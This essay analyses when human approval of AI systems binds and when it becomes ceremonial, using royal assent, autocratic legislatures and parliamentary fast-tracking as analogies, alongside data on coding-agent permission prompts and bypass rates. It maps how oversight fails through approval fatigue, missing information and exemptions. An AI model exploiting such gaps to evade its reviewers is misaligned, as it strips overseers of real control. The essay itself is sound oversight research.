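# How to Tell Whether Human Oversight of Advanced AI Still Binds or Has Become Ceremonial

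## What makes human approval binding or ceremonial

Royal assent is the monarch's agreement to a bill, and no bill becomes an Act of the British Parliament without it. The monarch can still legally refuse, but the last to do so was Queen Anne in 1708, over a bill for settling the militia in Scotland, according to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* (2007). Heads of state now handle assent as part of their normal paperwork, according to the University of Sydney (2019), and the UK Parliament's glossary entry *Royal Assent* describes it as a formality.

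An approval process is any step at which a person or body, the overseer, must consent before an AI system acts, a company releases it, or an agency uses it for a decision. The operator is whoever wants the action or release to go ahead. Approval is binding if a refusal would change the outcome and the overseer would refuse when there is good reason. It is ceremonial if the rules require it and the overseer gives it, but it has no effect on the outcome, even though it leaves the same signature as binding approval.

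The Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot had a vocabulary for this. In *The Cabinet*, the first chapter of his book on the English constitution, *The Cabinet* separates the "dignified" parts of a constitution, which win the reverence of the population, from the "efficient" parts, which do the governing. The Queen headed the first and the Prime Minister the second. She had no veto left, wrote Bagehot, in *The English Constitution*: if both Houses unanimously sent up her own death warrant, she would have to sign it. But he did not think the dignified parts useless. They attract the loyalty that the efficient parts then spend, or in his words, "They raise the army, though they do not win the battle." An approval step over an AI system can work the same way. It may change no decision and still make people readier to accept the decisions, which is one reason to worry about it. (Rulers who keep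 powerless parliaments have related motives.)

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the standard explanation for why ordinary organisations do this too. Laws, professions and public opinion determine what a proper organisation should have, such as a personnel department, a safety office or an accounting procedure. Organisations that adopt these gain legitimacy and money, whether or not the new structure helps the work. But the rules are too general to fit the particular work, so following them exactly makes the work less efficient, and close inspection would only record the mismatch. The organisation therefore "decouples" its formal structure from what its people actually do. Inspection becomes ceremonial, data on results are no longer visible, and staff solve practical problems informally. The arrangement depends on a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which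 everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job and overlooks the anomalies.

Nobody in this account has to be lying, which I think is easy to miss when a company's review process looks hollow.

 

Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where outsiders have trouble judging the output. A defective car, for example, is easier to identify than a poorly educated high-school graduate. By analogy, approval of AI should be most likely to become ceremonial where reviewers seldom learn whether what they approved turned out well. The analogy is weaker for work such as programming, where a failed test can expose a bad change within minutes. The 1977 paper is a theory with illustrations, so it gives a reason to look for decoupling in a given company but no estimate of how often it occurs.

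### Where people approve AI

At the lowest level, an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a task over many steps, asks its user to approve single actions, such as running a command or changing a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this blurs the line between user and overseer, because the person who wants the task finished must also prevent harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign of reflexive clicking. That is plausible, though most prompts concern safe, routine commands, and a plan gives a user more to disagree with than a command does.

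One level up, people approve code changes. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as writing in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. The usual controls rely on colleagues being able to question the code's author later, which they can't do once an agent's session has ended. How much people still review is harder to establish. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 changes that agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. Of those with any recorded review, 58.77% had reviews only from other agents and 10.14% only from humans, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review of open-source AI projects generally falls as signs of automation rise.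 But the gap in human review between AI-written and other code vanished once the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific accounts may explain much of the gap.

People also approve AI outputs in decisions about individuals, such as parole rulings, loans and military targets. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), relying on work by Human Rights Watch and others, describes officers who approved a targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mostly to confirm one demographic characteristic.

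The highest level of approval covers model releases and the decisions of boards and regulators. The overseer usually approves a whole system or policy, so one refusal can stop many actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight of how a system behaves over time and "compliance" oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. The framework mostly concerns systems already in use, so it applies only indirectly to release decisions. Approval is also harder to test at this level, because an error rate can be estimated from thousands of permission prompts but not from a board's three release decisions.

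### Two counterfactual questions

An approval binds only if the overseer would have objected if given good reason to, and an objection would have changed the outcome. Both conditions concern things that did not happen.

A reviewer's power to intervene and their diligence in using it can fail independently. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button, or a workplace that ignores the reviewer by default. Even the most conscientious reviewer cannot make approval binding under those conditions. A user may also have a working "deny" button and still click "approve" on whatever comes up.

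Asking whether the process could have finished without the human is a weaker test than asking what would happen if the human refused. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) builds a taxonomy on the weaker test. A person is a "gate" if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and a "switch" if it runs by default but they can step in to stop or change it. A required sign-off is a gate, and a period in which someone may veto an automatic action is a switch. Royal assent is also a gate, so a gate can be ceremonial. Baum and Laux agree that a person who rubber-stamps at a gate provides no oversight, and they argue that a well-prepared person at a switch may protect people better. For that reason they prefer the EU AI Act's demand for effective oversight to the wording of EU data protection law on decisions "based solely on automated processing", which a perfunctory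 human presence could satisfy.

Royal assent passes the first question, at least in law, and fails the second. A refused bill would not become an Act, but convention keeps the monarch from refusing even a bad one. A formal power that its holder never uses can still be useful to someone else. In January 2019, lawyers were debating whether ministers could advise the Queen to withhold assent, and Public Law for Everyone's *Can the Government veto legislation* (2019) objected that this would give the Government an unqualified veto over legislation.

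Human approval may still be binding when the overseer approves everything, if everything was fine. Baum and Laux note that an overseer who watches and chooses not to intervene changes no particular output, but may still have been ready to stop a defective one. An unused veto is therefore hard to interpret. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that when reviewers pass most outputs unchanged, the model may be good or the review may be ceremonial. An overseer who refused every request would also satisfy the definition, so a fair assessment has to count the good requests refused as well.

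Kasneci and Kasneci use "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. Ceremonial approval is a wider category because it also includes capable reviewers who have decided never to object. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, modeled on "greenwashing", for talk of a "human in the loop" that makes a system sound safer without showing what the human does. They suspect humanwashing wherever the human has no evident effect on decisions. The lack of an evident effect is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it is weak proof by itself, because a careful reviewer of sound decisions has no evident effect either. Both papers make arguments about a danger, but neither estimates how common it is.

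### The four links

An approval process stops a bad case only if the case reaches the overseer in time, the overseer recognises it as bad, the overseer objects, and the objection prevents the case from going ahead.

Other writers have arrived at similar lists. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need evidence they can use, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in and some way to change what happens, and approval becomes "largely formal" without these. Sterz and colleagues give four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (knowing enough about the situation and what to do), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Those are properties of a person. The links are events in the life of a case, which makes them easier to count. The match is rough:

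| Link | Conditions in Sterz and colleagues | Preconditions in Gaube and colleagues | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case reaches the overseer in time | Epistemic access | Available information | The alert arrives after the agent has acted |
| The overseer recognises it | Epistemic access, self-control | Detecting and interpreting the information | A tired reviewer takes a dangerous command for a routine one |
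| The overseer objects | Fitting intentions, self-control | Capability, including willingness | The reviewer also has a target to meet |
| The objection stops it | Causal power | Authority and a feasible intervention | The stop button does nothing |

The chance of stopping a bad case is the product of the four, each conditional on the ones before it:

P(stop) = P(reach) × P(recognise | reach) × P(object | reach, recognise) × P(obey | reach, recognise, object)

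If each of the four links holds 90% of the time, the process stops only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of bad cases, so roughly a third get through even though each link looks reliable. To stop 95% of them, four equal links would each have to hold almost 99% of the time. The product also cannot exceed its weakest factor. If three links hold 99% of the time but reviewers recognise only one bad case in five, the process stops about 19%, and improving the other three links cannot raise that above 20%.

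The conditions in the formula matter. Suppose separate tests on the same set of bad cases show that each link works in 90% of them. The process stops 90% of the cases if the same tenth defeats every link, but only 60% if each link fails on a different tenth. The figure of 66% follows from separate tests only if the links fail independently, and they may not. For example, an operator may obey nearly all objections because nearly all require little sacrifice, while the case that most needs stopping may require a large one.

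The product covers only cases that somebody submits. Oversight can also work when operators drop or change a proposal because they think a refusal is likely. If operators abandon half of their bad proposals this way, and the process stops 66% of the rest, about 83% of the bad proposals fail, though the abandoned ones don't appear in the overseer's record. But operators who know that the overseer never refuses have little reason to hold back.

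Britain has a disputed example in Queen's Consent, a procedure separate from royal assent. Royal Central's *The Queen's Consent and legislative veto powers explained* recounts a Guardian report, based on documents, that the Queen's lawyers persuaded ministers in the 1970s to change a draft law to conceal her private wealth. Buckingham Palace called claims that she had blocked a law "simply untrue". If the report is right, the influence came before any formal refusal, so a list of refusals would not include it.

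### Façade, decay and infeasibility

Ceremonial approval can come about in three ways, which people often run together.

Sometimes human approval is ceremonial from the start because the operator wants the appearance of human control and never meant the overseer to have any. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in EU data law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that a proposed directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role. Under rules like these, an operator could reduce its duties by adding a nominal human. This gives operators a motive but doesn't show that any particular operator acted on it, and Meyer and Rowan's account shows how a hollow procedure can also arise among people who sincerely believe in it.

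Approval can also bind at first and later become ceremonial. Bagehot described constitutions that keep an "outward sameness, but hidden inner change", and observed that the Crown had still had a real choice of ministers a century before he wrote. With AI, the change can take an afternoon. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. Sterz and colleagues explain that a good system makes this worse, because turning one's attention elsewhere is rational when the system is nearly always right, and people grow careless after a long run without bad consequences. Some users go further and turn off approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

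In other cases effective approval was never feasible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action in a long agent task "impossible by construction". *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, argues that a narrow tool does one technical job and leaves the officer to judge whether the result makes sense in context, while a general-purpose model does the analysis itself. On this view, an agency can't check the model's work properly without spending the time and expertise that the model was supposed to save.

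The argument is strong where checking a piece of work means redoing it, as with a long intelligence summary. It is weaker where checking takes much less effort than doing the work. It also does not rule out limits that people set in advance. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking in a self-driving car, where nobody can approve the braking as it happens but someone can adjust the thresholds that trigger it.

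The three causes call for different remedies. More training will not help a reviewer whose objections the operator always meant to ignore, and even a sincere operator cannot give a reviewer time to read ten thousand actions an hour. Yet the causes can look identical in the records. The officers who took twenty seconds over a target may have had a role that was only ever for show, grown used to agreeing, or faced more cases than anyone could examine, and we cannot tell which from the twenty seconds alone.

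## Why autocracies keep legislatures and elections

An unbroken run of yes votes in an autocratic parliament is as hard to interpret as an unbroken run of approvals from a human reviewer. The members may agree with the ruler, fear him, or have already got what they wanted. Political scientists have tried to narrow the possibilities by asking why a ruler who could do without a parliament keeps one, since a ruler who wants information from it has reason to run it differently from one who wants a show of support.

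Most autocrats keep a legislature and seek its approval to pass laws. Tavana and York (2025), in *Legislative Cooptation in Authoritarian Regimes*, count 87 authoritarian regimes in 2020, of which 55 always needed legislative approval to pass a law and another 23 usually did. Williamson and Magaloni (2020), in *Legislatures and Policy Making in Authoritarian Regimes*, find a similar pattern for 1946 to 2010. The rules required a legislative vote in more than 80% of regime-years (one regime in one year), and in practice rulers always or usually respected such rules in more than 90%. Both papers use country experts' ratings from the Varieties of Democracy project. Few of these legislatures had strong committees or expert staff, so most could approve laws without having much say in writing them.

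### Buying cooperation

The best-known explanation is co-optation, in which a ruler gives potential opponents a stake in the regime so that they will work with it. Gandhi and Przeworski (2006) model a dictator who may need other people's cooperation to produce wealth and may also face a rebellion. He can offer policy concessions (laws closer to what his opponents want) or rents (private benefits such as money and business favours). He concedes more on policy and shares fewer rents when he needs more cooperation, and gives more of both when the threat of rebellion is greater. The model assumes that concessions require a legislature or something like it. If this explanation is right, parliament should include real opponents, and laws should move towards what they want when the ruler needs their help.

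Tavana and York object that Gandhi and Przeworski treated the mere presence of parties in a legislature as evidence of co-optation, which doesn't show whether anyone voted differently. They tested this more closely in Kuwait, where cabinet ministers sit and vote in the National Assembly, so each roll call shows what the regime wanted. They collected more than 150,000 individual votes on over 3,000 laws passed between 1963 and 2016. Elected members voted against the ministers 10% of the time, and occasionally the assembly passed a law that the ministers opposed. Members cooperated more when the regime had more to give. When oil revenue was one standard deviation higher, cooperation was 2 percentage points higher. Appointing a minister from an ideological group had a similar effect on that group's members.

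These effects are modest, and the oil measure captures how much money the regime had rather than who received it. The data also cover only laws that passed, not bills that the assembly voted down or that ministers never submitted because they expected to lose, so the 10% probably understates how far the assembly constrained the regime.

Some rulers give opposition parties legislative posts in exchange for fewer protests rather than for votes. *What do legislatures in authoritarian regimes do?* (Jensen 2012) collects short answers from ten political scientists, including Ora John Reuter on Russia. The Communist Party received a leadership post in the regional legislature after 42 of the 105 regional elections held between 2007 and 2012. Using data on 3,900 Communist protests, Reuter and Graeme Robertson found that in regions where the party had such a post, it held about 26% fewer protests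 over a year. The regime may have given posts to the branches that were already quieter, which would exaggerate the effect. But if the estimate is roughly right, a legislature can help a regime even if it changes no laws.

Joseph Wright's *Do Authoritarian Institutions Constrain?* (2008) argues that dictators who depend more on domestic investment than on natural resources create binding legislatures, because investors want a credible limit on what the ruler can do. Barbara Geddes, another of Jensen's contributors, suspects that the link between legislatures and growth has a different cause. Autocrats who hold elections need campaign funds, and the businesses that supply them expect their property to be protected in return. The dictator or his ministers can arrange that privately, without the legislature.

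### How a legislature can restrain a ruler

*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) focuses more on the ruler's allies than on his opponents. They observe that few dictators control enough resources to govern alone. If a ruler holds 30% of the power in a country and it takes 60% to govern, he must recruit allies who hold another 30%, and he promises them a share of what the government brings in.

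The ruler has an incentive to break his promise to his allies and keep the money. No court can enforce the bargain, so the allies can punish him only by backing a challenger, and he will retaliate against them if the challenger fails.

The allies also have trouble knowing when he has cheated. In the model, ruling yields benefits in good times and nothing in a crisis, and the ruler knows more than the allies about whether there is a crisis. Suppose four years in five are good, and the ruler secretly keeps everything in a quarter of the good years. The allies then go unpaid in 40% of years, half of them because of a crisis and half because of theft. If they revolt whenever they go unpaid, they will overthrow honest rulers too, but if they never revolt, the ruler can steal every year.

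An ally thinking of revolt also has to guess what the others will do. Each has a slightly different private impression of how much the challenger would give them. (If they all knew the offer exactly, the outcome could depend entirely on what each expected of the rest.) Let *b* be what a loyal ally receives if the ruler survives, *r* the punishment for joining a failed revolt, and *q* the share of allies who must join for a revolt to succeed. A loyal ally gets nothing if the ruler falls. A rebel gets the challenger's offer, minus *r* if the revolt fails. At some offer, *s*, an ally is indifferent between the two:

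P(revolt fails) × b = s − P(revolt fails) × r

An ally at this tipping point cannot tell where his own impression ranks among the others'. Every turnout from none to all is equally likely as far as he knows, so the chance of failure is simply *q*, and

s = q × (b + r)

If a revolt needs half the allies to join, and a loyal ally's share (*b*) and the punishment are both 1, allies will revolt for any offer above 1. If the ruler openly stops paying, *b* falls to zero and an offer of 0.5 is enough. More challengers can make that offer, so open cheating carries a risk for the ruler that secret cheating does not.

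A legislature, politburo or governing council helps here. Regular meetings under known rules let the allies see more of what the government takes in, how it shares the proceeds, and when the ruler breaks those rules. They no longer have to revolt on suspicion in bad years. The ruler also loses fewer allies to misunderstandings, which explains why he might accept a body that restrains him.

But the allies' ability to see cheating restrains the ruler only if they can act on it. Suppose he grows stronger, so that nine allies in ten must join a revolt and the punishment for failure is 4. Even if he openly pays nothing, the tipping offer is now 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, more than three times what an honest ruler used to pay. Or suppose his own share of power rises from 30% to 45%. Everyone else now holds 55%, less than the 60% needed to govern, so no coalition can replace him even if his allies see him steal.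 Boix and Svolik predict that rulers will abandon their institutions when power shifts markedly in their favour. In terms of the four links, the legislature helps the allies learn of a bad case and recognise it, but they can stop it only if they have enough power of their own.

For evidence, Boix and Svolik use data on when dictatorships have legislatures, and histories of the Soviet Politburo and of Mexico under its long-ruling party. They measure the balance of power indirectly, by how concentrated a country's exports are and by whether the Cold War had ended. Both correlate with the existence of legislatures as the model predicts, though neither comes close to measuring whether allies could mount a revolt.

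Brazil under military rule is a better example of the last step. In December 1968, Congress refused to lift the immunity of a deputy who had given a speech the military considered insulting. Scott Desposato recounts in Jensen's collection that the military began removing and jailing legislators the next day, and that Congress stayed essentially closed for several years. The deputies had recognised a bad case and objected publicly, but they could not enforce their objection.

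Under this model, an observer should look at how the ruler behaves between votes, because a restrained ruler may face few refusals if he keeps his agreement with his allies. If he starts skipping meetings, withholding accounts or filling the body with people who depend on him, and his allies do nothing, they have probably lost the power to punish him.

### Information, display and quarrels inside the government

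Rulers also want to know what is going wrong in the country, and frightened subordinates may not tell them. Rory Truex, writing on China in Jensen's collection, argued that the National People's Congress serves mainly to supply this information. As of 2012, its full session had never voted down a law or a nomination, but its deputies submit thousands of motions and opinions a year, which ministries have to consider. In 2010, deputies from Ningxia reported water shortages, and the government responded with a 1.13 billion yuan irrigation project for 200,000 villagers. On this view, an observer would learn little from the votes and more from whether ministries act on the motions.

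Schuler, in *United Front*, a book on Vietnam's National Assembly, doubts that a legislature is a good way for a regime to learn about citizens' complaints. Petitions and online comments also convey complaints, and because they do so privately, they are less likely to set off collective protest. In Vietnam the party vets every candidate and bans campaigning, so voters have little reason to study the candidates and deputies have little reason to represent voters. The party could reward deputies for reporting accurately, but if it knows enough to judge their accuracy, it hardly needs the reports.

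Elections can mislead a ruler for similar reasons. Brazil's military party did very well in 1970, when censorship was tight and many voters stayed home. In 1974, when censorship was looser, many of those abstainers voted against it. Schuler also cites scholars who think Mikhail Gorbachev may have loosened controls partly because he took the Supreme Soviet's docile debates as evidence of public support.

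In Schuler's own account, single-party regimes use legislatures and elections to display dominance and legitimacy. Near-universal turnout and near-unanimous votes, even on controversial laws, make resistance look pointless. The proceedings have to be public to have this effect, and serious public dissent would undermine it. This rules out the other functions, because a legislature cannot check the ruler or bring him unwelcome facts without looking divided.

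In November 2010 a little-known Vietnamese deputy, Nguyen Minh Thuyet, used a televised session to propose a vote of no confidence in the prime minister over a state company's debts of more than $4 billion. Nobody punished him, which seems to contradict Schuler's theory. Schuler's explanation is that party leaders delegate real authority to the government, so some of them benefit when deputies blame the government rather than the party for failures. Even dramatic, unpunished dissent can therefore be part of the display. His theory predicts lively criticism on matters that the party has delegated and near silence on matters that it controls itself.

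Ben Noble and others have studied disputes among officials. According to Williamson and Magaloni, Noble's study of Russia shows that ministers and the president use the slow passage of bills through the Duma, the lower house, to discover and fight one another's plans. In one case, the government rejected a proposal to change how the state prosecutes tax crimes, and Vladimir Putin then sent it to the Duma himself. Other officials had time to find out about the bill, delay it and amend it before it became law. Deputies had little independent influence, but the procedure mattered because it exposed the president's plan before it took effect. An observer who counted defeated bills would miss this, but one who compared the first draft with the final text might see it.

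### Whether the institution adds anything

All of these explanations face the objection that institutions may reflect power without creating any. A ruler designs a parliament to suit the balance of power he already faces, so if regimes with parliaments last longer, that balance may explain both the parliament and the regime's survival. Thomas Pepinsky, who has pressed this objection hardest, reports in Jensen's collection that specialists on Indonesia and Malaysia seldom study the legislature's effect on policy, because ministries and informal networks made most of it. Indonesians joked that a deputy's job under President Soeharto was to show up, sit down, shut up and get paid. Pepinsky thinks the assembly's purpose was to maintain a "useful fiction" of democratic legitimacy.

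Comparisons between autocracies with and without legislatures have another weakness. Schuler points out that nearly every single-party regime has a legislature, and that countries without one are often consolidating a new regime amid violence, which could by itself explain their poor growth.

Boix and Svolik accept much of the objection, since institutions in their model fail without a credible threat of revolt, but they argue that a legislature adds something once that threat exists. In *Constraining Dictatorship*, Meng goes further, arguing that some arrangements change the balance of power itself, though ordinary parties and legislatures usually do not. Between 1946 and 2008, autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87% of the time and a legislature 85% of the time, so the mere presence of either cannot explain why some regimes outlast their founders and others collapse.

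She opens by comparing Tanzania and Guinea, which both had a single party, a regular assembly and scheduled elections after independence. Tanzania also adopted term limits, named the vice president as successor, and kept elites in the vice presidency and the defence ministry for long periods. In Guinea, Ahmed Sékou Touré left the posts of prime minister and defence minister vacant or abolished for over half his time in office, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average. When he died in 1984, the army seized power and dissolved the party and the assembly, while Tanzania's ruling party is still in office.

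Meng argues that a powerful post constrains the leader because its holder gains resources and followers of his own, and because everyone can see whom to rally around if the leader breaks his promises. An observer can therefore check who controls soldiers or money, how long they have held the post, and whether the rules name a successor, which is more specific than checking whether a parliament meets. The two countries illustrate the argument but don't settle Pepinsky's objection, since Touré may have kept rivals out of strong posts because he was already strong enough to do so.

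Concentrated power also seems to affect what a legislature may do. The Kellogg Institute research project *Legislative Institutions and Performance in Authoritarian Regimes* proposes that regimes ruled by one person generally share power only by giving coalition members a voice. Those members can bring a problem to the ruler's attention but can't stop him from going ahead.

An institution that gives others real power may endanger the ruler it was supposed to protect, which Paine calls the threat-enhancing effect of power-sharing. The best recent evidence supports this. Bryce Hecht's *The Legislative Power-Sharing in Non-Democracies Dataset* (2025) estimates how much influence legislatures had over policy and state resources in 6,814 country-years from 1946 to 2023. Earlier researchers could mostly record only whether a legislature existed. When Hecht (2025) repeated their studies with the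 new measure in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power Sharing and Autocratic Survival*, the finding that legislatures prolong autocratic rule disappeared. If anything, rulers who shared more power through the legislature were more likely to lose office to coups and revolts. This correlation doesn't prove that sharing power caused them to lose office, because rulers who already feel threatened may share more power, but it does undermine the standard claim that legislatures make autocrats safer.

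Jun Koga Sudduth's work with Nam Kyu Kim suggests why parties and legislatures may protect autocrats from some coups but not others. In *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow*, Sudduth explains that these institutions reduce coups in which one member of the ruling group replaces another, because insiders can use them to press their complaints without risking violence. They have no significant effect on coups that aim to throw out the whole regime, since a seat in parliament is no use to plotters who want to abolish the system. Such coups made up more than 62% of all coups between 1946 and 2010.

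Rulers and deputies may also settle into an arrangement that neither side wants to disturb. In *Mutual Restraint* (2026), Hummel studied voting and the fate of bills in Kyrgyzstan's parliament from 2016 to 2020. Deputies kept their criticism within limits the regime would tolerate, and the regime mostly left low-stakes criticism unpunished. By allowing it, the regime learned something about what people wanted and gave possible challengers a safe outlet. Occasional dissent therefore doesn't prove that a check is working, because deputies who object only where it's safe will still dissent sometimes.

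Such limits can also tighten without any change in the formal procedure. RFE/RL later reported that the consequences for Kyrgyz deputies who said no to President Sadyr Japarov included criminal cases, wiretapping allegations and pressure on relatives. In November 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the president and the security forces made all important decisions. Kyrgyzstan still had a parliament at the time, with elections coming up.

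### Why an operator might keep human approval

These theories apply to AI only by analogy, and the main difference is how the procedures begin. Autocrats have often set up parliaments for show, whereas most approval steps over AI systems were not created to deceive anyone. An engineer who makes a coding agent ask before it deletes files usually wants somebody to catch a bad deletion. The theories are more useful for explaining why a company or agency keeps an approval step that no longer matters, even though dropping it could save time. They suggest possible motives but don't show how common any of them is among AI operators.

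Some of those motives require an approval process that works. Others, sometimes including legal cover, require only a nominal signature, which may be enough to escape rules on fully automated decisions. Legal cover is the motive that most closely matches Pepinsky's useful fiction. If it is the operator's motive, we would expect the operator to record carefully who approved each decision but show little interest in how long reviewers looked or how many errors they missed. A sincere but badly run office might keep the same records, so the operator's reaction to an offer to measure the errors is a better sign.

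Public trust works similarly until something goes wrong, since a review that changes nothing can still reassure customers. Schuler's account of Vietnam suggests that an operator may also welcome some visible refusals. A review board that occasionally blocks a minor feature makes the process look genuine, and the board can take the blame when a product it approved does harm. So an observer should ask whether the board has ever refused something that senior management cared about. The comparison is weaker when approval is always unanimous, because unanimity advertises a dictator's strength but may only make a company's customers suspicious.

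An operator that keeps the approval step for information needs honest objections. Each time a user rejects an agent's action, the developer learns something that may improve the next version. But the developer can learn from an objection without obeying it, just as a Chinese ministry can act on a motion even though the congress never votes anything down. The step may therefore make future systems safer without stopping the action the reviewer objects to. It also becomes worthless to the operator once people click "approve" out of habit, so the operator has its own reason to check whether this is happening. An operator that mistakes habitual approval for satisfaction repeats the error that Schuler's sources attribute to Gorbachev.

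Noble's Russian case suggests a fourth motive, internal coordination. If a model release needs signatures from the legal, security and product departments, each learns what the others are planning and has time to demand changes. The executive who signs last may never have refused anything, yet the release may differ a good deal from the first proposal. The final signature could therefore be ceremonial while the process before it has real effects. But a department that nobody consults gains nothing from this bargaining, and neither does the public unless someone in the process represents it.

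Boix and Svolik's model suggests why an operator might want approval that binds. Customers, employees or investors may cooperate only if they believe that the company will not release a dangerous system when money is at stake. A binding approval step makes this easier to believe, provided that they can see when the company ignores a refusal and can hurt it by leaving. Meng's argument implies that it also helps if the overseer controls something the operator cannot do without, such as the credentials needed to deploy a model, and if the operator cannot quickly replace the overseer.

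The comparison is reasonable for boards and release committees, where several parties depend on one another. It hardly applies to a single user approving an agent's actions on their own computer, who is both operator and overseer and has nobody to reassure. It also leaves out many of the people at risk. In the model, the ruler cheats the same allies who can overthrow him, but an AI system may harm people who never bought anything from the company and can't put pressure on it by withdrawing their cooperation.

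## Which AI decisions reach a human, and when

Most autocrats put their bills to a vote in parliament, but legislators had paid policy staff in just under a third of the roughly 3,700 regime-years that Williamson and Magaloni studied. Bills often reached a chamber where no one was equipped to examine them.

Williamson and Magaloni's percentages exclude years when the legislature was inactive, such as when a ruler had closed it. Approval statistics for AI have a similar gap. The 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code excludes every command that ran without a prompt. Before asking how well people review AI actions, an observer needs to know what share of the consequential ones they see.

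Anthropic's August 2026 figures for Claude Code give a rough idea of how often actions reach a human. 62% of users had at some time bypassed or silenced the permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Neither figure measures the share of actions that went to a human for approval. The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" once, months ago, and a session that starts with the checks off may run a few commands or thousands.

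Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer. The company had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending an email) by its customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. We can't infer from the overall 73% how many of the irreversible actions people checked, because checking all of them instead of none would change it by less than one percentage point.

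Human involvement also fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users, who grant more independence, may bring harder tasks. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, and Anthropic can't see reviews that customers do in their own systems. Still, if people were saving their attention for the hard cases, we would expect involvement to rise with difficulty.

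Since mid-August, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user chose another default. An automated classifier checks each action, and the user hears about an action only if the agent asks for help after a block, or if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This probably lowers the share of actions that a person sees. It may also make the tool safer, since the classifier stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did in Anthropic's tests. But that protection comes from the classifier, so an operator shouldn't describe it as human approval.

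### Which subjects stay off the agenda

An overseer may see most decisions and still miss the ones that matter most to the operator. Schuler (2018), in *Position Taking or Position Ducking?*, tested his prediction that Vietnamese deputies criticise only what the party has delegated to the government. Using automated content analysis of the assembly's debates, he found that deputies took positions on issues the public cared about, but only on delegated ones. In his book, Schuler traces debates on contentious topics to party leaders, who mobilise deputies as proxies against government officials. Even an angry debate may therefore cover only what someone in the leadership wanted discussed.

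For an AI company, an observer could compare the decisions the review board examined last year with those that took up most of senior management's time. A board that examines chatbot features but never training runs, internal use of new models or the loosening of safeguards has a gap like the Vietnamese assembly's. If management put every item on the agenda, the board's tough questions are weak evidence that it would hear about a problem management preferred to keep quiet. A board that can call up a case nobody submitted is better placed to learn of such a problem.

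The analogy is weak on motive. Vietnam's Communist Party keeps its core matters from deputies on purpose, while a company may leave something off the list because nobody there thought it was dangerous.

### Who can exempt a decision

*Parliamentary Rules in Democratic Backsliding and Resilient Design* (Rogers, 2026) describes how elected governments have used procedure to weaken their own parliaments. Most of these parliaments began with real power, so they are a better comparison for an approval step that used to work than a dictator's assembly is.

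The favourite method is the fast track, a shortened procedure for urgent bills. In Serbia, the share of bills that used it rose from around 42% before 2000 to nearly 72% in 2014. Hungary used it to pass an amendment to its freedom of information law less than 48 hours after the bill was introduced. After two members asked for urgent treatment, a committee considered the request for 12 minutes, and the chamber accepted it two hours later. Members then had three hours to propose changes. That evening the committee rejected all of them in under five minutes, and the chamber debated the bill for 64 minutes. It passed the next morning. Parliament went through every stage, but hardly anyone had time to read the bill, find a fault and persuade a colleague.

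Rogers accepts that parliaments need some way to act quickly. Problems arise when the grounds for urgency are vague, when a bill's supporters decide whether it qualifies, or when nobody can challenge their decision. On paper, Slovakia reserves its fast track for extraordinary cases such as a threat to fundamental rights, but the government can invoke it alone and without review. In the first 100 days of the government that Robert Fico formed in 2023, over 72% of the bills passed were fast-tracked, including one that abolished the Special Prosecutor's Office.

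By these standards, Claude Code's permission system is very loose. A user can exempt a whole category of commands without giving a reason or asking anyone. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking for approval. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which in practice allow nearly anything. It's unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. Such exemptions are reasonable for someone's own scratch files but harder to defend when the commands can reach a database that other people depend on.

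Auto mode removes some of this power. It ignores the broadest exemptions while running, and its classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. The user can still leave auto mode and take the blocked action, unless an administrator has locked the settings.

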